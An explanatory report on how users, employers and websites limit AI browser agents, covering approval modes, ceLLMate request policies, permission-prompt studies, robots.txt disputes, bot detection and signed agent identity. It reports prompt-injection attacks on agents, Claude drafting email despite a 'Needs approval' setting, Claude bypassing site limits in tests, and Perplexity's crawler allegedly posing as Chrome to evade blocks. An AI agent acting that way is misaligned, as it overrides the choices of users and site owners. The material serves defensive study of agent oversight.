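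In the older side panel, manual approval begins with a plan. For the flight change, Claude would list the airline's site and its intended steps, and the traveller could approve the plan or send it back. Claude would then work alone on the listed sites and ask before visiting any other. The newer side panel has no plan and uses automatic approval by default. If the screening blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the traveller, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking about every step. Anthropic still suggests considering manual approval for work that involves money or messages sent in the user's name.

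Permission to "always allow" a site lasts until the user revokes it in the extension's settings. This permission is broad because looking up a fare and cancelling a booking can happen on the same site. Narrower permissions require more clicks, which some users resent. In a forum thread from early 2026, *Web lookups now require authorization per site?*, a user of the coding editor Cursor called its site-by-site approval "pretty useless". Someone replied with instructions for turning off approval for all browser actions, and warned that the agent could then send data anywhere.

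Michael and Roesner tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that some settings did not do what their labels suggested. In Claude's chatbot, they set a connected email app to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from their request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not require a prompt. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, where it opened Gmail freely. OpenAI's current cloud browser narrows that gap by asking before each new site.

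### Which limits a user can switch off

| Limit | Who can lift it |
|---|---|
| Claude asks before each ordinary step | The user, by changing mode or always allowing the site |
| Software screens each of Claude's actions | The user, by choosing "Skip all approvals" |
| Claude asks before entering sensitive information or granting another program access | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| Claude makes no purchases, creates no accounts and deletes nothing permanently | Nobody outside Anthropic |
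| Claude stays off the sites on an employer's blocklist | The employer's administrator |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser asks before each new site | The user |
| Lockdown Mode disables ChatGPT's agent mode | The user on a personal account; the workspace owner at work |

The third row is uncertain because Anthropic's guide contradicts itself. The company writes that Claude "doesn't pause to ask" under "Skip all approvals", but also that these steps need explicit permission in every mode.

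OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, in February 2026 and offered it first to organisations (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*). Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, noted its arrival on personal accounts on 5 June. The setting is meant to keep data, such as a passport number, from leaving ChatGPT if an injection makes the model take it. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, stops ChatGPT from fetching images or downloading files, and disables agent mode (OpenAI, *Lockdown Mode*). An injection in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

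With agent mode disabled, the traveller can't have ChatGPT change her flight. She can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, but that chat then lacks its protection while the agent is logged in to her booking. The setting is useful for discussing confidential documents with ChatGPT but does little to make a web agent safer. It also doesn't change the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

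### Controls for employers

An employer can give Claude an allowlist, which confines it to named sites, or a blocklist, which overrides anything an employee has permitted. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* recommends starting with a short allowlist and extending it. The lists restrict only Claude. If an employee types a blocked address in the built-in browser of Claude's desktop app, the page opens under a warning banner, but Claude can't act on it.

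Administrators can also switch the extension off for everyone or, on some plans, for particular roles. Claude can't use an employee's password manager until an administrator enables the connection. To stop staff from using the extension with another organisation's Claude account, administrators have to set a separate policy in Chrome. The extension is on by default for most organisations, but off for those that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Even after an owner at one of those organisations turns it on, Claude can't open any sites until the owner permits some.

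In ChatGPT, an administrator can assign employees a Lockdown Mode role, which overrides any other role that gives them more access. The administrator then chooses which connected apps they can still use. OpenAI says that reading from a trusted app is less risky than writing to it, and that writing is most dangerous when an outsider might see the result.

Employers can use logs to reconstruct what happened, but logs don't prevent anything. OpenAI gives some enterprise and education administrators records of app activity. Anthropic records changes to at least one of its browser settings through a compliance interface, but doesn't list them as separate events in the ordinary audit log.

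Both kinds of list apply to whole sites. An employer could allow Claude on an airline's website so that staff can change their flights, but the same entry would also let Claude open the page for cancelling them.

### ceLLMate: rules about requests instead of clicks

In December 2025, Meng and colleagues at UC San Diego published ceLLMate, a Chrome extension that enforces rules about particular steps an agent takes. Restricting the agent's clicks would be unreliable, because a click is only a position on the screen. A rule against clicking 246 pixels across and 1,023 down would block "Pay" in one window and "Help" in another. A rule about the word "Pay" would fail if the airline renamed the button "Confirm". The agent can also reach the same page by many routes, as the search on DuckDuckGo showed.

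However an agent tries to change the booking, the browser must first send the airline's server a request. The request's method, usually GET to fetch something or POST to submit it, and its address normally identify the operation. ceLLMate intercepts each request and uses ordinary code to check it against the rules. The check is the same whichever agent made the click and whatever a malicious page led it to do.

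#### A policy for the flight change

The website's developers first publish an "agent sitemap", which gives each important request a name. The airline's might contain these entries:

| Request | Named action |
|---|---|
| GET /booking/view | ViewBooking |
| POST /booking/change/select | ChooseFlight |
| POST /booking/change/pay | PayChangeFee |
| POST /booking/cancel | CancelBooking |

Next, someone writes policies that allow a named action, deny it, or allow it on a condition. Meng and colleagues expect the site's developers to do most of this, but an employer's administrators or a trusted outside group could do it too. A policy for the fee could read:

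```json
{
  "name": "pay_change_fee_leq",
  "effect": "condition",
  "actions": ["PayChangeFee"],
  "condition": {
    "name": "allowIfFeeLeq",
    "parameters": {
      "maxFee": {
        "type": "number",
        "description": "The highest fee the agent may pay."
      }
    },
    "args": ["feeTotal"]
  },
  "description": "Pay the change fee if it is at most ${maxFee}."
}
```

Here `feeTotal` is the amount shown on the airline's page, and ceLLMate uses the sitemap to find it. A short function, `allowIfFeeLeq`, compares the two numbers.

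The traveller writes no code. She names the airline and asks the agent to move her Friday flight to Saturday for a fee of up to $60. A language model then picks the smallest set of policies that covers the task and fills in the limit. It sees her request and the policy descriptions but no web pages, so text on a page can't influence the choice. She checks the result in a dialog, and from then on only she can change it:

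```json
{
  "domain": "airline.example",
  "selected_policies": {
    "view_booking": {},
    "choose_flight": {},
    "pay_change_fee_leq": { "maxFee": 60 }
  },
  "allowed_domains": ["images.airline.example"]
}
```

The agent can now open the booking and choose a flight. ceLLMate allows a $45 payment but blocks an $80 one. It also blocks requests that would send her passport number to an unlisted site, and it blocks a cancellation because no policy in the set covers it. Two $45 payments would each be allowed, so an optional counter can limit the agent to one.

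ceLLMate would still allow the payment if the agent picked Sunday by accident and the fee was $45, unless the policy also restricted the date. It wouldn't detect an injection that made the agent type something harmful into a form it was allowed to submit.

#### What the tests found

Meng and colleagues tested three models on choosing policies for 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. Each model chose exactly the right set at least 94% of the time in every category. The models did less well when a shopping task also required a number, such as a price limit, getting everything right in 26 to 31 of 32 cases. One error came from confusing a wishlist with a shopping cart. The user is supposed to catch such errors in the dialog.

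To test the blocking, the researchers used WASP, a set of prompt injection attacks on web agents. These often fail against recent models, so the researchers assumed that an attacker already had complete control of the agent. They wrote scripts for all 12 of WASP's attacks on GitLab, a site for storing code, including deleting projects and stealing access tokens. ceLLMate blocked all 12 while permitting the agent to read and comment on a GitLab issue. Each attack needed an action outside the permitted set, so the test shows that ceLLMate can enforce a policy, but it didn't measure whether people would choose strict enough policies. The researchers left out WASP's attacks on Reddit, which are mostly phishing and harassment, because those need only an ordinary comment.

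ceLLMate added little delay. A series of 11 page visits took 13.9 seconds without it, 14.9 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries (7.25% more) and 16.0 seconds with 300 entries (15% more). An agent usually waits longer than that added time for its model to respond.

Getting sites to adopt sitemaps is a harder problem. The researchers wrote their GitLab sitemap by hand, and a site must update its own whenever the underlying requests change. Where entries are missing, the user is no safer than before. Meng and colleagues argue that developers want to protect their users, which is plausible for a bank, but an airline that would rather have no agents on its site has little reason to write and maintain a sitemap.

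### How people use permission prompts

The largest datasets come from coding agents, which edit programs and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than danger, but they show that people were reading the plans. The newer browser side panel no longer shows plans, even though users seem to examine them more than any other kind of request.

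Users approve actions automatically more often as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so some had switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. Others may just be tired. Programmers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. Software that infers a user's preferences from her past approvals could therefore get them wrong, because she may have given some approvals out of fatigue.

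*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them, the user had turned approval off. In 31 of the reports, the approval prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever that script contains.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers saw a prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. They had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for its product. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped, the check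 missed 17%, and the company conceded that the check was "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

These results apply only partly to the web. A traveller may tire less than a programmer, who may see hundreds of technical prompts a day, because she sees fewer and plainer ones. But mistakes on the web can be harder to undo, since nobody can unsend an email, while a programmer can often restore an old version of a file. There is little evidence on automatic checks in the browser. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which included browser tasks, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models with the check on. Only 0.09% succeeded with all permission checks off, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result.

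#### Studies closer to web use

For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through the same 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned tasks, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading the user's private messages. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those that an AI reviewer referred to them. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information.

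The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unwanted actions, 40%, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action and 54% for those with the AI reviewer, though the difference from the AI reviewer group could be chance. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. A "never" rule would have stopped every unwanted look at private information without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. All three groups felt about equally in control. No real money or data was at risk, and the rules' four broad categories may have left people little choice but to pick "ask".

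Even an attentive user can approve an unsafe action, because a prompt shows only the next step. Suppose someone tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injection makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the prompt looks fine. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers such requests, half of which were unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps cut this to 32.5%, and a summary of the combined consequence cut it to 24%, though the difference between 32.5% and 24% could be due to chance.

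The better prompt also took longer to read, a median of 33 seconds instead of 16. At that pace, the traveller would need over 16 minutes to approve all thirty steps of a flight change, probably longer than it would take her to change the flight herself.

People in these two studies caught far more bad requests than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that bad requests were common, making up seven of the 18 requests in Yan's study and half of those in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request among many harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary browsing. The two studies therefore probably overstate how vigilant users would be in everyday use.

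OpenAI's watch mode relies on users watching the agent work, which has similar limits. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), supervising a web agent helped people avoid manipulative pages, but it also narrowed their attention and tired them. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live page, and often missed actions as the page changed.

### Should the user decide because the user bears the loss?

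The traveller pays the change fee, and only she knows whether flying on Saturday is worth $60 to her. That is a good reason to let her decide, and an argument against Anthropic's ban on purchases, which takes away a choice about her own money. Anthropic also tells her that she remains responsible for what Claude does in her browser.

A stake in the outcome gives the traveller a motive to choose well, but she also needs time and information. The experiments can't show how much the motive helps, because their participants had nothing to lose. Users of Claude Code can lose real work, yet around June 2026 a quarter of their interactive sessions still began with all approval prompts turned off. That may be reasonable if prompts interrupt them all day and they would catch only one danger in seven. A $60 limit set in advance makes better use of what the traveller knows than thirty requests to approve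 a click. Yan also suggests narrower rules, for a particular recipient or amount, but has not tested whether people would commit to them.

Many users never choose a setting. Most of the artists on Squarespace had not turned on its switch against AI crawlers. If Claude's users are similar, they will keep automatic approval because Anthropic selected it. In October 2026 the company announced the same default for most Claude apps on three of its paid plans. Anthropic's figures suggest that automatic approval is safer than having users approve actions out of habit, which is a reason to trust the company's software rather than leave the decision to the user.

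The argument that users should decide because they bear the loss doesn't extend to harm to other people. In Yan's study, 17 of the 23 people who received the prompt let the agent read private messages, which would also expose what their friends had written. Anthropic advises against using Claude on sites that contain other people's personal information, but leaves the decision to the user, who has less to lose than those people do. At work the employer often bears the loss, which supports letting administrators overrule staff but doesn't ensure that they will protect customers or patients. For example, a hospital administrator can turn on Claude in Chrome, but the patients whose records it might then access have no setting of their own.

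## 2025 to 2026: agents, robots.txt and blocking

An airline has no setting of its own in Claude or ChatGPT, but it can use robots.txt on its website to ask agents to stay away, or program its server to refuse them. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and site owners disagreed about whether robots.txt applies to a user-triggered fetch, a page request that an AI service makes because a user has just asked for something. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of these fetches by Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites. On its network, fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than fifteenfold over 2025.

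### Does the file cover a page that a user asked for?

OpenAI uses a fetcher called ChatGPT-User for user-initiated requests. It tells site owners that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to these requests, since a user starts them. According to PPC Land, earlier documentation listed ChatGPT-User among the crawlers that site owners could control with robots.txt, but OpenAI later removed it from that list. GPTBot and OpenAI's search crawler are still on the list.

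Google lists user-triggered fetchers as a separate category in its documentation and says they generally ignore robots.txt. Perplexity, the AI search company behind Comet, says the same about its fetcher, Perplexity-User, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. Anthropic, by contrast, promises that its bots follow robots.txt, including Claude-User, which fetches pages for people who ask Claude a question.

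Anthropic makes that promise about robots.txt for its "robots (crawlers and fetchers)" and deals separately with the browsers it hosts for Claude to use on tasks. *Duet is a polite agent* (Loosemore, 2026) found that the hosted browser used by Duet, Anthropic's forthcoming personal agent, adds "claude-agent" to the name it sends to websites. An airline can therefore recognise this browser, but it shouldn't assume that the promise covers it.

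The best argument for an exemption is that nobody expects an ordinary browser to consult robots.txt. If the traveller asks an assistant to open the airline's baggage rules, it loads one page, once, while she waits to hear what is on it. Koster was trying to control programs that worked through a whole site with nobody waiting. A rule that binds her assistant but not her browser would restrict her choice of tool, which matters most to people who find ordinary web pages hard to use.

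Site owners can reply that a browser shows a person the page with its advertisements and links, while an assistant gives the page to software and shows the person only a summary. Chen and colleagues think this difference arguably brings the fetch under robots.txt. Often the user only asks a question, and the software chooses which pages to open. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that one question can set off 10 to 40 fetches, all of which sites pay to serve. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports the view of Cloudflare, which sells the remedies, that site owners bear most of the costs that agents create.

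The exemption is easy to defend when a user pastes in a link, but much harder when she asks an open question and the software fetches thirty pages. The airline can't tell these cases apart because its server receives the same kind of request in both. Liu and colleagues observed that the standard doesn't settle the matter.

### Cloudflare accuses Perplexity

On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to reach sites whose owners had barred them. Customers had complained that Perplexity was still reaching their pages after they had disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them by name. Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, gave each a robots.txt file that disallowed every bot, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity's answers included details of the sites' content.

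Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, further requests arrived labeled as coming from Chrome on a Mac, from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It estimated that this undeclared crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared ones. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared crawler for its customers. It ran the same test on ChatGPT, whose fetcher stopped crawling after reading robots.txt.

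Perplexity replied that its agents are not crawlers, because they fetch a page only when a user asks something specific and do not store it or train on it. It also accused Cloudflare of confusing Perplexity's traffic with that of Browserbase, a company that rents out cloud browsers. Perplexity said it used Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

If Perplexity is right about Browserbase, Cloudflare's estimate of millions of requests is far too high, but that would not explain how a site that had refused every bot ended up in Perplexity's answers. Perplexity's argument that users trigger its fetches does explain it, because Cloudflare's staff had asked the questions themselves. Their test could not show that Perplexity crawled such sites unprompted. But the argument does not justify posing as Chrome, the more serious part of the accusation, because a company that believes it is entitled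 to fetch a page can do so under its own name.

### Amazon adds ChatGPT's fetcher to its file

In November 2025, Amazon used robots.txt against user-triggered fetches. It had already disallowed GPTBot, and Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025) reports that it then added ChatGPT-User and OpenAI's search crawler. Earlier that year, it had also acted against crawlers tied to Meta, Google and Perplexity. In November it also demanded that Perplexity's Comet browser stop buying from its store, and the dispute went to court.

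A disallow rule is partly a bargaining position for Amazon, as it is for some publishers. Server costs alone are unlikely to explain these rules, because Amazon earns roughly $56 billion a year from advertising, which depends on people browsing its pages, and it was building its own shopping agents. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was talking to makers of other agents and expected to "find ways to partner". Walmart, Etsy and Target, which have less to lose, had by then agreed to sell through ChatGPT or offer an app inside it. Amazon's rule for ChatGPT-User is a weak way to keep ChatGPT out, because OpenAI says that rules of this kind may not apply.

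### Who reads robots.txt: the "Fetch, Read, Reuse" study

Chen and colleagues tested how the fetchers behave from 15 September to 10 November 2026. They built two websites, one behind Cloudflare's network and one that visitors reached directly, and logged every request to both. For each trial, they created a new page containing codes that nobody could guess. They then sent the page's address to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI (the maker of Grok) and asked it to quote one of the codes.

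A correct code in the answer proved that the service had read the page. Each address also carried a tag for the service being tested, so the researchers could match each logged request to a service, whatever name the visitor gave. To detect stored copies, they asked about a second code on the same page. If the answer was right and the log contained no new request, the service had reused a stored copy.

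| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's position on user-triggered fetches | Rules "may not apply" | Follows robots.txt | None stated |
| Name sent to the site | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | An ordinary browser on a Mac |
| Requests for robots.txt | None seen | Within the hour before 99.9% of page requests | None that the researchers could attribute |
| Page requests per question (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
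| Network addresses used | 235 | 47 | 7,774 |
| Reuses a page for other customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time before answers reflect a changed page | From about 30 minutes | A day or more | A day or more |

Claude-User read robots.txt in the second before its first page request and then kept the rules for about an hour. If the airline adds a rule, Claude may take that long to apply it. The result for xAI is less certain than the one for OpenAI. Fetchers request robots.txt automatically, without the researchers' tag, so a request that appears to come from a Mac browser could have come from anyone.

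Chen and colleagues also tested ten consumer apps, with less conclusive results. One requested robots.txt before fetching its first page, and five, including ChatGPT, did not. The results for Claude and Meta AI were unclear, and the other two fetched no pages.

All three services answered one customer's question with a page they had fetched for another. An ordinary browser never does this, which weakens the comparison with a browser. Reuse spares the site some traffic, but the owner can't count how many people received the content, and customers may not get a corrected page until the next day. OpenAI's answers were sometimes out of date even after it had fetched the new version.

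A busy server can send an instruction called Retry-After, which specifies how long a visitor should wait before trying again. When the test sites set a ten-second wait, no service waited and then retried. Anthropic's fetcher gave up, which spares the server just as well, while xAI's sent its usual batch of overlapping requests.

#### What the study leaves open

The robots.txt file on both test sites allowed everything, so the study shows which fetchers read the file but not whether they would obey a refusal. Chen and colleagues write that OpenAI and xAI "do not honor robots.txt", which goes slightly beyond their evidence, especially for xAI. Still, a fetcher that never reads the file can follow it only if another of the company's programs reads it for the fetcher. Anthropic's fetcher could in principle read a refusal and ignore it, but Willison tried the fetcher in May 2025 and found that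 it "appears to obey robots.txt".

TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, has some data on whether bots obey robots.txt. Search Engine Journal reports that in the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. The figures for ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot were similar. TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the company has promised. The ChatGPT-User figure therefore shows how much OpenAI uses its exemption, not that it broke a promise.

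Chen and colleagues tested fetchers that look things up, not agents that buy or post. They saw no sign that any fetcher ran a page's scripts, which a modern booking form usually needs, so none of them could have moved the traveller's flight. Fetchers may also treat an established airline's site differently from the two new domains used in the tests. The researchers left Google's fetcher out of the main tests because it failed too erratically.

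### Why the training opt-out does not help

In October 2026, four AI companies backed a shared signal for opting out of AI training. It does not settle this dispute, because it covers only what a company does with a page after fetching it. A purchase need not involve training, so an airline could refuse training and still allow agents to book seats, or allow training on its public pages and refuse all agents. Even for training, Anthropic will follow the signal only if a site's robots.txt file has no rule for ClaudeBot, its training crawler; otherwise it will follow the ClaudeBot rule.

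### Blocking by name and address

Site owners who want to enforce a block, rather than request one through robots.txt, have to configure a server or pay a company such as Cloudflare to do it. In the simplest method, the server compares the name each visitor sends with a list and, if it matches, returns an error code instead of the page. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, recommends this for user-triggered fetchers because most of them ignore robots.txt. It is already common. Servers deliberately refused 23.8% of crawler requests in September 2026, according to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026).

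Blocking by name works only on agents that identify themselves accurately. In *The limits of Claude's web access*, Saxton (2026) found that CNN's server refused Claude but sent the same page to an ordinary request. xAI's fetcher identifies itself as a Mac browser, so it would pass that check. Blocking by name therefore puts companies that identify their agents at a disadvantage and gives the others a reason to keep disguising theirs.

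Network addresses are harder to fake than names. OpenAI publishes the addresses that ChatGPT-User uses, so the airline can check whether a visitor using that name really comes from OpenAI. The check catches visitors that falsely use a trusted name, but not those that use neither the name nor the addresses. xAI's fetcher used a new address for almost every request, spread over about 1,260 networks. Chen and colleagues looked up 100 of the requests by hand and traced 62 to internet and phone companies that also serve ordinary households. An airline that blocked those networks would also block people trying to book flights.

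Blocking a bot's IP addresses can also backfire when the company that runs it follows robots.txt. Anthropic warns that such a block may stop its bots from reading the file, so the block might not work as a lasting opt-out.

Companies other than the site owner can also decide to block an agent. Saxton found that Claude Code refused to open pages from Reddit, the BBC and The Economist, without sending the sites a request, because they were on Anthropic's own blocklist. Anthropic doesn't publish its criteria for the list. Search Engine Journal reports that since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training and agent crawlers, but not search crawlers, from pages with advertisements on all new domains. This default applies unless the site owner changes it.

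### Detecting agents by behaviour

A site can also watch how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested how well this works on seven web agents, including ChatGPT agent, Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Comet. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying in a forum. Each agent made about 1,000 visits, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. A script on each page recorded 418 features of the visitor's browser and system, such as screen size and time zone, and 50 features of the visitor's behaviour.

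The browser features were of limited use because several agents ran in browsers that looked alike, but behaviour was far more revealing. Some agents pasted whole phrases into a box instead of pressing keys, or repeatedly deleted and retyped the same text. Some jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page, or scrolled in sudden leaps. A classifier trained on these recordings could tell all seven agents from people and from one another, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

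The comparison favours the researchers' classifier because they trained and tested it on the same agents and tasks, while Cloudflare has to judge unfamiliar visitors on millions of different sites without driving customers away. Students at one university are also a narrow sample of human behaviour. Someone who uses a password manager pastes text, and someone who navigates by keyboard may hardly move a mouse. Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may act more like people, and an AI company could make its agents do so fairly easily by adding small delays and mouse movements.

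### Human-verification tests

A site that suspects a visitor is a program can present a test such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Saxton encountered one when an automated request to Booking.com returned a challenge instead of the page. The traveller can solve the puzzle herself if she is watching a local agent, but an agent working while she sleeps will be stuck.

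CAPTCHAs no longer reliably separate people from programs. Wang and colleagues note that agents can use their models' reasoning to solve them. Anthropic promises that its crawlers and fetchers will not try to bypass CAPTCHAs, so the tests stop programs whose makers have made such a promise but may let through those from less scrupulous makers. A model may also act against its maker's promises. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, October 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had worked around site restrictions in tests and internal use.

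### Signed agent identity

Names, addresses and behaviour are all clues that a site has to interpret. A signed agent identity is proof, because the visitor attaches a cryptographic signature that only its maker could have produced. The main method is Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare helped to develop and which is still a draft at the IETF. If the traveller's cloud agent used it to open her booking, it would work like this:

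1. Beforehand, the AI company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests the booking page, the company's software uses the private key to sign parts of the request. These include the airline's domain and the time at which the signature expires. The request also states where to find the public key.
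3. The airline's server, or Cloudflare acting for it, gets the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if someone else made the signature, altered the signed parts or sent the request too late.
4. The server now knows which company's agent is visiting and applies the airline's rule for it.

Each signature covers the domain of the site it is sent to, so a dishonest site can't reuse one to pose as the agent at the traveller's bank. The airline can also stop keeping lists of addresses. It could let one company's agent change bookings, limit another's to reading fares, and challenge all unsigned visitors. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, and Browserbase's *Showing up on the web with agent identity* describes the method as "a cryptographically signed proof" of who an agent is.

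The signature identifies the agent's maker but not the person using it. If one ChatGPT user creates a hundred false bookings, the airline sees only that ChatGPT's agent made them, and may have to block every ChatGPT user. Cloudflare has introduced a Hashed User ID to address this. Rijo reports that it lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A hash is a code computed from other data in a way that is hard to reverse, so the site can recognise a returning account without learning whose it is. Neither the signature nor the hashed ID shows whether the traveller agreed to pay the change fee.

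Signing is also voluntary. Wang and colleagues point out that malicious operators can refuse to identify themselves, and even well-meaning companies may sign inconsistently. An unsigned visitor could be a thief, an agent whose maker has not adopted the method, or a person using a browser. As long as most visitors are people who don't sign, the airline can't refuse every unsigned visitor.

### Why a local agent looks like its user

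All these methods work better on cloud agents than on local ones. A local agent shares the traveller's browser, connection and login. It also sends the airline's cookies, small files that a site stores in the browser to recognise a returning visitor. The airline's server therefore receives nearly the same requests whether the traveller or the agent clicks "Change flight". The only difference left may be how the visitor types and moves the mouse.

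Signatures are harder to use here as well. If the AI company put its private key in software on millions of computers, somebody would soon extract it and use it to sign their own requests. The company could have its servers sign each request instead, but then it would learn every address the agent visits. It also has little reason to sign requests at all, since an agent that looks like a customer can access whatever the customer can.

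The argument over robots.txt also applies to whether a local agent should have to identify itself. Unlike a spelling checker, an agent can buy forty airline tickets in a minute or be tricked into sending a traveller's passport number elsewhere, and the airline may have to deal with the consequences. This weakens the argument a traveller might make that the airline has no more right to know about her agent than about her spelling checker.

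### What it costs to block the wrong visitor

Sites deal with more agents each year. TollBit estimated that there was one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits at the end of 2025, up from one in 200 at the start of that year (TechRadar, *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*). The security company HUMAN found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year (Fortune, 2026). Training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI traffic, so the agents started from a very small base.

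While agents remain rare, even an accurate detector will flag mostly people. Suppose local agents make 10 of every 10,000 visits to the airline's site. A detector that recognises nine of the ten and mistakes 1% of human visitors for agents would flag nine agents and about 100 people. A puzzle would delay each of those people by a few seconds, but if the site blocked them, the airline could lose some of their bookings. This may be one reason Cloudflare's detection let six of the seven agents through.

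Blocking an agent by mistake can also turn away the customer who sent it. Neely's *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (The Verge, 2026) summarises reports that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customer accounts for security reasons and that Delta stops them from booking tickets. Those blocks are deliberate, but sites also block agents by accident when the agents trigger systems built to stop fraud and scraping. Ginzburg's *If you block an AI agent* (2026) warns that an agent turned away by one business will recommend another, though Ginzburg runs an AI company and has an interest in saying so.

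The sales at stake still look modest for a large shop. Modern Retail's figures for late 2025 suggest that ChatGPT supplied about 36% of the visits that reached Walmart through links on other sites. Those visits were less than 5% of Walmart's total, so ChatGPT accounted for under 2% of all visits. This includes only people who clicked a link in ChatGPT, not purchases by agents, which nobody seems to have measured across the web. Amazon could give up that much traffic to protect its advertising, but a small hotel that relies on being found might not want to take the risk.

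Site owners can also lose visitors by choosing the wrong setting. Fox warns that Cloudflare's "Block" setting for AI training also stops Google, Apple and Microsoft's crawlers from reading the site for search, while "Disallow AI Training" does not affect search. Blocking Googlebot also removes a site from Brave's search engine, which Claude uses to search the web. An airline that meant only to keep its fares out of training data could disappear from the search results that travellers and their agents use to find flights.

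## Early 2026: proposed permission files for agents

In January 2026, *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues) proposed agent-permissions.json, a file in which a website can list what agents may do and what needs a person's approval. In the paper's example, a travel assistant may check seat availability but needs a person's consent before paying for a booking. A robots.txt file can't express that rule, and an airline that blocks every agent loses the customers who sent them. The researchers publish the file as the Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group, which has members from universities and companies but is not an IETF working group.

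### Location and contents of agent-permissions.json

An agent looks for the file at the site's address followed by /.well-known/agent-permissions.json. Individual pages can override that default with a link tag, a line of HTML that points to another file, so an airline could set stricter rules for its payment page. The file is in JSON, a text format for structured data that most programming languages can read. Marro and colleagues describe four top-level fields:

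- `metadata` gives the version of the format, the date of the last update and the file's author.
- `resource_rules` lists what an agent may do with particular parts of a page.
- `action_guidelines` contains instructions in ordinary English.
- `api` points to interfaces that programs can use instead of the web pages.

Each resource rule combines a verb, a selector and an "allowed" value of true or false. The verb names an interaction, such as `read_content`, `click_element`, `submit_form` or `upload_file`. The selector identifies the part of the page the rule covers, in the notation used to style web pages (CSS). For example, `#pay-fee` means the element labeled "pay-fee" in the page's code, and `*` means every element.

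A rule can also have modifiers. These can limit how often and at what hours the agent acts, cap how many actions it performs at once, or require a person's confirmation.

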